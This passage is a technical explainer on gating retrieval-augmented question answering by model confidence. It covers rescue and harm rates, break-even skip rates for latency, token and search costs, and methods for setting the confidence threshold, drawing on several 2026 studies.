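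accuracy of perfect choice = accuracy of never retrieving + rescue rate

accuracy of perfect choice = accuracy of always retrieving + harm rate

Perfect choice therefore beats never retrieving by the rescue rate and always retrieving by the harm rate. Its lead over the better of those two policies, called the headroom, is the smaller of the two rates:

headroom = min(rescue rate, harm rate)

Dong and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 2,000 TriviaQA questions. In one version the system searched an index of Wikipedia, and in the other it chose from a pool of passages prepared in advance, where a useful one was much easier to find. The rates below are for the model reading five passages.

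| | Wikipedia index | Prepared passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 54% | 54% |
| Rescue rate | 14.7% | 33.7% |
| Harm rate | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| Right after retrieval | 56% | 84% |
| Right with perfect choice | 69% | 88% |
| Headroom | 13.2 points | 3.7 points |

The better the retrieval, the less a gate can improve accuracy. Retrieval from Wikipedia barely changed average accuracy, but it changed the outcome for more than a quarter of the questions, so a gate that could tell which answers retrieval would correct and which it would spoil would be very useful. With prepared passages, a gate could still save lookups, but it could add at most 3.7 points over always retrieving. It would lower accuracy if it skipped more lookups that would have corrected an answer than lookups that would have spoiled one.

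### What confidence gained in practice

The ceiling assumes unlimited retrieval. Dong and colleagues also tested how well confidence works under a cap on the average number of passages per question. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the closed-book answer, and the system read zero, one or five passages depending on that score. They compared this system with the best simple policy under the same cap, which either read the same number of passages for every question or chose among those numbers at random. They chose the thresholds and the simple policy on one part of the data and measured accuracy on the rest.

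Seven settings of about 2,000 questions each covered two models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. The gains are in accuracy points over the best simple policy.

| Questions | Model | Passages | Headroom | Gain at 0.5 passages per question | Gain at 2 passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8B | Prepared | 3.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 8B | Prepared | 2.1 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
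| MS MARCO | 8B | Prepared | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | Wikipedia | 13.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Natural Questions | 8B | Wikipedia | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 32B | Wikipedia | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 32B | Wikipedia | 12.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Confidence helped in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, when retrieval was capped at an average of half a passage per question. The gain comes from choosing which questions get the limited passages. With the prepared TriviaQA passages, Qwen3-8B was right on 54% of questions from memory and about 78% after reading one passage. Giving one passage to a random half of the questions would bring accuracy to about 66%. Giving the passages to the half the model is less confident about wastes fewer of them on questions it can already answer. This gain can exceed the headroom because the headroom comparison includes always retrieving,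 which the cap rules out.

With a budget of at least one passage per question, the system could retrieve for every question, so choosing which questions got passages mattered much less. The system could still gain by avoiding passages that would make an answer worse, but the gains were substantial only on Wikipedia. The largest was 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where the system skipped retrieval on 61% of questions and did better than with any fixed number of passages.

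Even on Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.6 points on Natural Questions despite 8.4 points of headroom, and the gain was not statistically significant. Retrieving five passages raised its accuracy from 24% to 32%, so skipping retrieval lowered accuracy on average, and the confidence score had to be good enough at choosing which questions to skip to make up for that loss.

The 3.5-point gain for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions also depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. That figure counts any answer that contains the reference answer as correct, which favors longer answers, and this model writes longer answers after reading passages. The gain fell to 0.6 points when an exact match was required. The gain for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA stayed at about 5 points under every measure.

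All these figures are based on passage counts and exclude the time needed to write the closed-book answer. Including that time turns the gains with prepared passages into losses. The figures also hold only if there are enough labelled questions to set the thresholds without overfitting.

The main limits are that all the questions have short factual answers and both main models belong to the Qwen3 family. In smaller tests on about 590 TriviaQA questions with prepared passages, the gain at half a passage was 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.9 for Qwen3.5-9B. At two passages, neither model's gain was significant. Each setting used only one retriever, and a different one would change the rescue and harm rates.

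### Whether to retrieve and how much to read

Confidence was much better at predicting whether a first passage would help than whether more passages would. Among the questions whose outcome changed at each step, Dong and colleagues measured how well low confidence separated answers that retrieval corrected from answers it made wrong. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 in the seven settings when going from no passage to one, but between 0.44 and 0.58, mostly indistinguishable from chance, when going from one passage to five.

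The definitions of rescue and harm partly explain the difference. Retrieval can rescue only a wrong answer and harm only a right one. So when the first passage changes the outcome, telling rescues from harms means telling wrong closed-book answers from right ones, which a self-check can partly do. The next step starts from the answer the model gave after reading one passage, and closed-book confidence probably has little to do with whether that answer is right.

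This AUROC also leaves out questions whose outcome stays the same, including all the wrong answers that retrieval cannot fix, so an AUROC of 0.7 for the first passage does not show that confidence can separate fixable errors from unfixable ones.

A system that could choose among zero, one or five passages was not significantly better than the best skip-or-retrieve gate in any of the seven settings. The retriever's similarity scores did help to decide how much to read on Natural Questions and MS MARCO with prepared passages (AUROC 0.69 and 0.61). But those scores exist only after a search, so a gate can't use them to decide whether to search.

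### Why "always retrieve" is a weak comparison

A gate can look good compared with a system that always retrieves five passages, even if its self-check adds little. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, Qwen3-32B answered 68.2% of questions correctly from memory and 61.6% with five passages. A gate that chose at random, with even odds, whether to retrieve for each question would score about 64.9%, more than three points above constant retrieval. The confidence gate scored about 7.6 points above constant retrieval but only 1.0 point above never retrieving.

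Reading five passages can also be the wrong choice. With the prepared TriviaQA passages and a cap of two per question, the adaptive system scored 1.3 points below the best simple policy that could read two or three passages for every question.

*Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) tests a gate that uses the model's uncertainty in the first 20 tokens of a closed-book draft to decide whether to retrieve. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the gate scored 62.2%, compared with 57.6% for always retrieving and 60.8% for never retrieving. Turning retrieval off for every question would therefore have achieved 3.2 points of the gate's 4.6-point gain over always retrieving.

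Even the remaining 1.4 points may not come from choosing the right questions for retrieval. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gate retrieved for about 0.1% of TriviaQA questions but scored three points higher than never retrieving. Retrieval on so few questions cannot add three points, so some other difference between the two runs must have contributed.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often retrieval would change the outcome above and below the gate's threshold, as a share of all questions in a development set.

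| Model | Questions | Uncertain, rescue | Uncertain, harm | Confident, missed rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 4.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 7.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 5.8% | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 9.8% | 20.0% | 0.4% |

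In five of the six rows, retrieval harmed more of the uncertain answers than it improved. But the paper's case for the gate assumes that retrieval helps on average when the model is uncertain and doesn't help when it is confident. The paper treats these counts as support because, for most questions, the model is confident and retrieval would not improve the answer.

The last column counts confident errors that retrieval would have corrected. For Qwen, the gate skipped retrieval on 60% of all the errors that retrieval would have corrected in Natural Questions and 73% of those in TriviaQA.

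### Larger commercial models

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested a retrieval gate on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered and stated its confidence, and the system retrieved up to five passages if the confidence was below that model's threshold. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

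Retrieval improved the answer in about 35% of cases, and low confidence predicted those cases with an AUROC of 0.63, which is not much better than chance. Unlike the AUROC in the Qwen3 tests, this AUROC compares the questions retrieval helped with all others, including those whose wrong answers stayed wrong, so it is closer to measuring what a gate has to predict.

The gate scored 0.483 on average, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.459 for a random gate that retrieved equally often. It beat the random gate in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the gate's lead must come from differences between runs, because with GPT-5.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA it retrieved for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than always retrieving.

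The evidence for a gate was clearest on TriviaQA with Gemini and Claude. For both models, always retrieving did slightly worse than never retrieving, and the gate beat both policies while skipping 81% of lookups for Gemini and 68% for Claude. On Natural Questions, however, Gemini's F1 was significantly lower with the gate (0.368) than with constant retrieval (0.415). The gate skipped retrieval on 55% of those questions, even though Gemini's threshold of 1.0 allowed this only when its stated confidence was at the maximum.

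Specialist questions can be even harder. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on the medical test MedXpertQA, retrieval rescued 66 answers and harmed 13, but confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance level.

### Predicting the gain directly

If confidence is an imperfect stand-in for the gain, a designer could train a model to predict the gain directly. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues compared two predictors trained under the same conditions. One predicted whether the draft was right, and the other predicted whether revision would correct or harm it. Both took the question, the draft and the five retrieved passages as input.

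Predicting whether the draft was correct raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over always revising. Predicting the effect of revision added another 0.2 to 0.7 points, but this additional gain was statistically significant with only one of the three retrieval methods.

Most of the useful information came from the passages. When the team hid them or replaced them with passages for another question, the second predictor's gain over always revising fell from 1.1–1.3 points to about 0.2.

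Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a similar pattern with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-10B. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual change in answer quality from retrieval, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Simple statistics about the words in the question reached only about 0 to 0.1. A trained predictor that read the question and the passages reached up to 0.50. Adding the closed-book answer brought the correlation to between 0.36 and 0.69, and adding both that answer and the one written after retrieval brought it to between 0.45 and 0.89.

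Word statistics are a cruder signal than a self-check, so these results do not show that closed-book confidence is useless. But the better predictors all need retrieved passages, so they cannot be used to decide whether to skip retrieval.

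## Does skipping retrieval save time and tokens?

Skipping retrieval saves time and tokens overall only if the system skips it often enough to make up for the time and tokens the self-check uses. The self-check runs on every question, including those that then go to retrieval. For those questions, the system writes an answer without retrieval, discards it and starts again.

### The break-even rule

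Let D be the cost of the closed-book draft and its self-check, R the cost of retrieving documents and writing an answer from them, and s the skip rate. The unit can be milliseconds, tokens or dollars. The average costs per question are:

cost with the gate = D + (1 − s) × R

cost of always retrieving = R

The gate is cheaper when D + (1 − s) × R is less than R, which simplifies to

s > D / R

If the self-check takes half the time or tokens of a lookup, the gate has to skip more than half of all questions to save any. If it takes as much as a lookup, the gate saves nothing even when it skips every question. The rule assumes that the skipped questions would have taken about as much to look up as the average question. It also compares the gate only with a system that retrieves for every question. A system that never retrieves uses no more per question than the self-check alone, so no gate of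 this kind can use less.

### What the self-check costs in milliseconds

Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B took about 107 ms on TriviaQA to write a closed-book answer and compute its log-probability. Retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering from it took about 132 ms. A gate would therefore have to skip about 81% of lookups (107/132) to break even, and one that skipped 70% would be slower than retrieving one passage for every question.

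The draft is slow because a model writes its tokens one after another. Each token took about 27 ms with Qwen3-8B and 49 ms with Qwen3-32B, while a longer prompt added comparatively little time. At 27 ms per token, 107 ms corresponds to an answer of only about four tokens. The search took only 18 ms for one passage and 27 ms for five because the index was in GPU memory. A slower search would raise R and make the gate easier to justify.

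The team timed 300 questions for each model on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, one question at a time, and estimated all other times, including every MS MARCO time, from token counts. Times in the table are in milliseconds and include retrieval. The last two columns give the gate's accuracy, in points, minus that of the best fixed or random policy, with no self-check, that takes no longer on average.

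| Setting | Self-check | One passage | Five passages | Break-even, one | Break-even, five | Gain, cap of 0.5 passages | Gain, cap of 2 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, prepared | 107 | 146 | 276 | 73% | 39% | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, prepared | 141 | 166 | 259 | 85% | 55% | −16.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, prepared | 185 | 196 | 275 | 94% | 67% | −6.2 | −0.4 |
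| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 107 | 132 | 201 | 81% | 53% | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 141 | 166 | 240 | 85% | 59% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 394 | 502 | 795 | 79% | 50% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 645 | 671 | 1,037 | 96% | 62% | +1.1 | +3.2 |

To save time compared with retrieving one passage for every question, the gate has to skip 73–94% of questions with the smaller model and 79–96% with the larger one. When the comparison is with five passages, which take longer to read, it has to skip 39–67% with the smaller model and 50–62% with the larger one.

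Under a cap of half a passage per question, using confidence to decide when to retrieve raised accuracy in all seven settings. At equal latency, it lowers accuracy in four of them. The largest loss is on Natural Questions with prepared passages, where one passage raises accuracy from 24% to 61%. Each self-check takes 141 ms, which is almost enough time to use a passage on every question, and the passage improves accuracy far more than the self-check does.

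The gains hold in three of the four Wikipedia settings. In these settings, with a cap of two passages, the gate skipped 61% of lookups for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, 86% for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA and 60% for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions. With prepared passages, it skipped 19% on TriviaQA and none on the other two datasets, so the self-check was almost entirely overhead.

Skipping retrieval 61% of the time saves time if the alternative is always reading five passages, where the break-even skip rate is 53%, but not if the alternative is always reading one, where it is 81%. A gate that reads five passages whenever it retrieves takes an average of about 107 + 0.39 × 201 = 185 ms, which is slower than reading one passage every time. The gate is still the better choice because reading one Wikipedia passage makes this model slightly less accurate than reading none. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, never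 retrieving is faster than using the gate and only one point less accurate. The same model's gain on Natural Questions depends on the lenient accuracy measure, as do the passage-cap results.

Dong and colleagues also looked for the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy's. When they used all the questions in each setting, a gate was the fastest such policy in only one of the seven settings, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia.

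### Fewer passages but more tokens

Sah and colleagues found the same problem in token counts across 27,000 runs with commercial models. Besides an answer and a confidence score, their gate's first call required a suggested action and a summary of up to two sentences, neither of which affected the decision. Whenever the gate triggered retrieval, the system had to call the model again.

| Policy | F1 | Tokens per question | Passages per question |
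|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 529 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 1,202 | 4.97 |
| Random gate | 0.459 | 1,037 (no self-check) | 3.93 |
| Confidence gate | 0.483 | 1,540 | 3.95 |
| Perfect choice | 0.523 | 1,055 (no self-check) | 3.97 |

The confidence gate used 20.4% fewer passages than constant retrieval but 28.2% more tokens.

The break-even rule explains this. The gate skipped about 21% of lookups, averaged over the three models. A plain closed-book answer already used 529 tokens, or 44% of what retrieving and answering used, so the gate would have had to skip more than 44% of lookups to save tokens, even if the confidence score added none. The gate's first call seems to have used about 590 tokens (the total of 1,540 minus 79% of the 1,202 for retrieving and answering), which puts the break-even skip rate near one half.

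The gate's retrieval rate varied widely between models, from 62.8% of questions with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 98.5% with GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the first call was therefore almost entirely overhead. The gate skipped retrieval for more than half the questions in only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset: Gemini and Claude on TriviaQA, and Gemini on Natural Questions. If the average token counts apply to each combination, the gate saved tokens only in those three. It also significantly lowered F1 for Gemini on Natural Questions.

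The models' stated confidence was far too high. It averaged 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.88 for Gemini and 0.66 for Claude, but only 36%, 38% and 23% of their answers, respectively, exactly matched the reference. Exact matching rejects some acceptable answers, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 40 points.

The gate's lead of 0.024 over the random gate does not isolate the effect of confidence. Sah and colleagues built the random gate afterwards from the runs that never or always retrieved, and those runs used neither the structured first call nor its prompt. A random gate that made the same calls would be a fairer comparison.

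The lead over constant retrieval is even less certain. The confidence gate scored higher in 16 of the 18 combinations, but only three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. Two favoured the gate (GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions and Claude on SQuAD), and one favoured constant retrieval (Gemini on Natural Questions). The average lead stayed at 0.016 when the team excluded failed calls, so those failures don't explain it. The retriever searched small collections, of about 6,000 to 18,000 documents, by matching words. A better search engine would change both the gains and the amount of text to read.

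### A self-check that reads only the start of a draft

These losses come partly from writing a whole answer before deciding whether to keep it. Wang and colleagues tested a gate called TARG (training-free adaptive retrieval gating), which stops the draft after 20 tokens. It measures uncertainty by the average entropy of those tokens, the margin between the two most likely tokens at each step, or the disagreement among five short drafts. The model then either reads five retrieved passages or writes a full answer without retrieval.

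Wang and colleagues give the expected number of tokens as

tokens with TARG = 20 + s × A₀ + (1 − s) × (C + A₁)

Here C is the length of the retrieved text, and A₀ and A₁ are the lengths of the answer without and with it. Constant retrieval uses C + A₁, so TARG uses fewer tokens when

s > 20 / (C + A₁ − A₀)

With 1,000 tokens of retrieved text and answers of equal length, the model only has to skip retrieval on 2% of questions to break even on tokens. The five-draft version needs 100 tokens instead of 20, which raises the break-even rate to 10%.

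Token counts make the method look more efficient than it is, because they count tokens the model writes the same as tokens it only reads. The table therefore shows seconds per question for the margin version, at the settings chosen for the main results.

| Questions | Model | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | TARG | Skip rate | Time saved against always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.95 | 6.41 | 5.12 | 66% | 20% |
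| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.13 | 5.96 | 3.89 | 88% | 35% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 6.22 | 4.59 | 70% | 26% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.38 | 11.45 | 10.40 | 99.9% | 9% |
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.30 | 11.57 | 10.72 | 89% | 7% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.30 | 11.55 | 10.31 | 99.2% | 11% |

TARG was faster than retrieving every time in all six cases, but the share of time saved was much smaller than the share of lookups skipped. Llama took more than ten seconds to answer without retrieval, so skipping almost every lookup could save only about a tenth of the total time.

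Wang and colleagues say the draft adds about 0.05 seconds, which fits some of their results better than others. In another test, Qwen retrieved for fewer than 0.1% of questions, so nearly all the added time should have come from the draft. The added time was 0.21 seconds on TriviaQA and 0.45 seconds on PopQA.

Never retrieving was even faster than TARG in all six cases, and more accurate than always retrieving, so a designer could have had all of the time saving without a gate. TARG was 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate than never retrieving, but as with Llama's gain on TriviaQA, it retrieved too rarely to explain the largest gain, which was for Llama on Natural Questions.

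The comparison with other gates has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested several gates on Natural Questions, allowing at most one retrieval per question. The table gives each gate's accuracy with the retriever used in the main results, followed by the share of questions sent to retrieval in brackets.

| Method | How it decides | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARG, margin | Uncertainty in the first 20 tokens | 41.4% (15%) | 57.6% (15%) |
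| SKR | A nearest-neighbour classifier | 40.2% (6%) | 56.2% (5%) |
| Self-Eval Gate | The model says whether it needs a search | 37.4% (22%) | 46.4% (32%) |
| FLARE | Low confidence while writing | 37.6% (100%) | 50.0% (99%) |
| Never retrieve | | 38.8% (0%) | 53.8% (0%) |

TARG scored highest, but SKR came within 1.4 points with about a third of the lookups. With a second retriever, TARG led for Llama, but the Self-Eval Gate was 0.4 points ahead for Qwen. Asking Llama whether it needed a search led to a score more than seven points lower than never retrieving.

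Repeating the check during an answer eliminated the savings. In one test with Qwen on Natural Questions, the system retrieved for 6.2% of questions and took about 4.1 seconds per question when it checked once. When it checked again after every block of tokens, it retrieved for 88.2% and took 20.6 seconds. Accuracy was 39.0% with one check and 38.8% with repeated checks.

TARG's advantage also depends on the length of the answer. Dong and colleagues' answers had about four tokens, so a 20-token draft would contain the entire answer and the break-even would go back to 81%. An even earlier score could still help. If the check costs c and finishing the closed-book answer costs F, the rule becomes

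s > c / (R − F)

Suppose the system decides after the first token, at 27 ms, and keeps that token if it exits. Finishing the answer takes another 80 ms, so the break-even falls to 27 / (132 − 80), or about 52%. This estimate is rough because the 27 ms also includes the time to read the prompt. It suggests that first-token confidence, which ranked short answers well in small models, could also be faster in practice.

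### Batching, caching and delays

Dong and colleagues timed a server that handles one question at a time. Busy servers process many questions together, and they can store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text appears again. The team notes that both would lower the relative overhead of the self-check, so a designer should measure D and R on the system that will run the gate.

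Caching helps most when several drafts share a long prompt. In *RKSC*, Sekar (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write eight answers to each of 30 science problems, with prompts padded with filler to about 1,000 tokens. Processing the shared prompt once instead of eight times cut the time per problem from 1,956 to 1,457 ms, or 25.5%. Caching should save less time on a trivia question because the prompt is much shorter, and it doesn't remove the time needed to write the tokens.

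A lookup after a failed self-check also means two model calls in a row. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which covers extra checks in reasoning tasks, notes that each call can add its own queueing and scheduling delay, which token counts don't include. It recommends reporting times for the slowest 5% and 1% of responses as well as the typical one. The slowest responses matter for a self-check gate because the questions it sends to retrieval wait for both calls, even when the average time falls.

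Questions that skip retrieval may not always be answered quickly, either. *Cost-Aware Query Routing in RAG* (2026) found that response times varied most when the model answered without retrieval, and attributed this to longer and more variable answers. That explanation is doubtful, since the same paper reports stable answer lengths across its strategies. Capping the draft's length would at least limit the risk of slow answers.

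### Paid searches and repeated samples

Search fees can greatly change how much skipping retrieval saves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed a price of $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the usual token price for the text they returned. Searching a customer's own files cost $2.50 per 1,000 calls. Google charged $14 per 1,000 web searches in August, after 5,000 free searches a month.

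The next table applies the break-even rule to GPT-6.2 Sol, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It assumes a prompt of 150 tokens, 2,000 tokens of retrieved text, and an output of 50 tokens for a short answer or 600 for an answer with written reasoning. The output includes the self-check, which is a confidence number, so a draft costs $0.80 per 1,000 questions without reasoning and $6.30 with it.

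| Source of documents | Lookup, short answer | Break-even | Lookup, with reasoning | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | $14.80 | 5% | $20.30 | 31% |
| File search | $7.30 | 11% | $12.80 | 49% |
| Own index, search cost ignored | $4.80 | 17% | $10.30 | 61% |

When answers are short and web search is paid, a gate saves money at almost any useful skip rate. Reasoning makes the draft almost eight times as expensive and can cancel most of that advantage. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, Claude can search repeatedly within one request, so a single question can incur several fees. Each extra search raises R and lowers the break-even skip rate.

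If each lookup were a paid web search, the gate that Sah and colleagues tested could either save or lose a little money. It used about 338 more tokens per question than retrieving every time, which at Sol's prices would add between $0.68 and $3.38 per 1,000 questions, depending on how many of the extra tokens were output. Skipping 21% of the searches would save about $2.10 per 1,000 questions.

Discounts for cached input make little difference to the cost of a short self-check. OpenAI charges 5% of the normal input price for cached text on its GPT-6.2 models, but output accounts for most of the draft's cost. OpenAI also takes 30–40% off token prices for some models when a customer can wait two to eight hours, but this doesn't help when someone is waiting for a reply.

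Repeated sampling can quickly use up the savings from skipping retrieval. *AB-RAG* (2026) took three samples per answer from Claude Haiku because the service did not provide token probabilities. Each call included the retrieved passages, about 1,100 to 1,200 input tokens, and cost roughly a tenth of a cent. The TriviaQA experiment took about 1,086 calls and cost about $1.42. Closed-book samples are shorter and cheaper, but a gate has to take them for every question.

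In the example with GPT-6.2 Sol, a returned answer plus ten samples would cost $8.80 per 1,000 short questions. The break-even with web search would rise from 5% to 59%, and the self-check would cost more than a lookup with file search or an in-house index. On Dong and colleagues' hardware, even three drafts written one after another would take 321 ms, compared with 132 ms for retrieving a passage and answering from it. Running the drafts in parallel would shorten the wait, but the model would still generate the same number of tokens.

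## How is the confidence threshold chosen?

Designers choose the threshold in four main ways. They pick a number by hand, work back from a retrieval budget, test many values on questions with known answers, or calculate it from the harm a wrong answer does and the compute retrieval uses. Only the last method accounts for how harmful a wrong answer is.

### A number fixed by hand

Some designers pick a round number. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 70 in its four-phase pipeline. Picking a number this way requires no data, but the same threshold can have very different effects on different models.

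Wang and colleagues used the same threshold for two models. The system retrieved whenever the average entropy of a draft's first 20 tokens was above 0.80.

| Questions | Model | Sent to retrieval | Accuracy, never retrieve | Accuracy with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 80.8% | 74.4% |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
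| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0% | 35.2% | 28.8% |

Llama could answer more of the questions without retrieval, yet the gate retrieved for it far more often, and its accuracy fell by more than six points on both datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lower entropy in models with sharper probabilities, but at a fixed threshold, lower entropy would trigger fewer retrievals. Something else must have raised Llama's entropy, perhaps longer and more freely worded answers.

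Small changes to a threshold can also matter. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) describes a system that scores how much a mental-health question needs outside information, rather than checking its own answer. At a threshold of 2.0, the system retrieved for nearly half of the questions. With the stricter final settings, which add a second threshold and a safety trigger, it retrieved for 9.0% of the questions in one test set.

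### A retrieval budget

Suppose a team can afford to retrieve for 30% of questions. It can collect the confidence scores for 1,000 typical questions, sort them and put the threshold just above the 300th lowest. For an uncertainty score, where high values lead to retrieval, Wang and colleagues write this as

τ = F⁻¹(1 − ρ)

Here τ is the threshold, ρ is the fraction of questions to retrieve for, and F⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value below which a fraction 1 − ρ of past scores fall. The method doesn't require the right answers.

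A threshold chosen to meet a retrieval budget may not meet it exactly on new questions. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven scores, two of them self-checks, with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. They split the questions in half at random five times, each time setting the thresholds to retrieve for 50% of the questions in one half and then applying them to the other. Retrieval in the second half exceeded 50% in 29% of the runs on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 66% of the runs on each of the other two datasets.

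Those figures look worse than they are. Chance alone would put about half of the runs over the target, and the average miss was only 1 to 3 percentage points. A team with a hard limit can still aim lower, and Qian and colleagues subtract a margin from the target:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of past scores, and δ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small. With 1,000 scores and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points, so a team with a 50% budget would aim for 45.7%. With 100 scores, the margin is 13.6 points. The formula assumes that future questions resemble past ones. In the HotpotQA tests, where retrieval corrected far more answers than it spoiled, aiming lower reduced one trained gate's accuracy from 33.8% to 32.0%.

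Setting the threshold to meet a compute budget does not limit errors. The threshold comes out the same whether 5% or 50% of the answers that skip retrieval are wrong. Guaranteeing a limit on that error rate requires labelled questions.

### The best result on labelled questions

A designer who has labelled questions can try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest accuracy. Dong and colleagues tried 41 values, spread evenly through the ranked scores, and discarded any that exceeded the passage cap. Sah and colleagues tuned each model separately, which gave thresholds of 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

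The sample used to choose the threshold has to be large enough, because the threshold that scores best may do so partly by luck. When Dong and colleagues used 120 questions, their single-threshold gates were 1.4 to 3.7 points more accurate on those questions than on new ones.

Tuning for accuracy also ignores the compute that retrieval uses. If a thousand lookups would correct only one more answer than they spoil, the tuned gate will still make all of them. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the extra correct answer matters.

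### A rule from costs

Let L be the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of retrieving documents and answering from them, in the same unit. For questions at a given confidence level, let a₀ be the share the model gets right from memory and a₁ the share it gets right after retrieval. The expected costs per question are:

cost of exiting = (1 − a₀) × L

cost of retrieving = R + (1 − a₁) × L

Retrieving is cheaper when

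(a₁ − a₀) × L > R

The system should therefore retrieve when the expected rise in accuracy, times the penalty for a wrong answer (L), exceeds the penalty for retrieval (R). This means the expected rise must be greater than R/L. The rise equals the rescue rate minus the harm rate at that confidence level. The calculation leaves out the draft and self-check because the system has already run them by this point.

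Sah and colleagues state the same rule but tuned their thresholds for F1. If the gain falls steadily as confidence rises, the rule reduces to a single confidence threshold, where the gain equals R/L.

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) gives an example in which tokens cost $1 per million and one more correct answer is worth $0.20. In one test, letting a model search raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and its average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. The extra 5,760 tokens cost about 0.6 cents, so searching has to raise accuracy by at least 2.9 points to be worthwhile. The actual gain was 4.2 points, only 1.3 points above that minimum.

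### Four confidence bands

The next table applies the rule to invented counts, with 1,000 questions in each confidence band. The last two columns give the value of the accuracy gain per question, measured in retrievals. Retrieval is worthwhile when this value is above 1.

| Confidence | Right from memory | Rescues | Harms | Gain in accuracy | Value if an error costs 50 retrievals | Value if an error costs 1,000 retrievals |
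|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 200 | 350 | 10 | 34 points | 17 | 340 |
| 40–70% | 550 | 150 | 30 | 12 points | 6 | 120 |
| 70–90% | 800 | 55 | 40 | 1.5 points | 0.75 | 15 |
| 90–100% | 960 | 12 | 9 | 0.3 points | 0.15 | 3 |

If preventing one error is worth 50 retrievals, the system should retrieve in the two lower confidence bands and skip retrieval in the two upper ones, so the threshold is 70%. Retrieving for the 2,000 questions in the upper bands would prevent only 18 errors, which would justify only 900 retrievals.

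The threshold rises to 90% when preventing one error is worth more than about 67 retrievals (1/0.015). Above about 333 retrievals (1/0.003), for example at 1,000, the system should retrieve for every question. The self-check then wastes time because it can't change the decision.

The system stops exiting early only because retrieval still helps slightly in the top confidence band. If retrieval made 12 correct answers wrong there and corrected 9 wrong ones, the system should exit early however heavily errors are weighted, since retrieval would make the answers worse on average.

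At the 70% threshold, 240 of the 2,000 exited answers are wrong. Retrieval would correct only 67 of them and would make 49 right answers wrong. A designer who assumed that retrieval fixes every error would instead retrieve whenever (1 − a₀) × L > R. The system would then exit only above 98% confidence if an error is as bad as 50 retrievals, or above 99.9% if it is as bad as 1,000. With the counts in the table, that assumption leads to far too many retrievals in the 50-retrieval case.

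The compute the self-check uses still matters when deciding whether to have a gate at all. If one error counts as much as 50 retrievals, the gate saves 2,000 retrievals over the 4,000 questions but loses accuracy equivalent to 900, for a net saving of 1,100. The gate is therefore worthwhile only if each self-check uses less than 27.5% as much compute as a retrieval (1,100/4,000). The self-check that Dong and colleagues timed on TriviaQA took about 81% as long as retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering from it.

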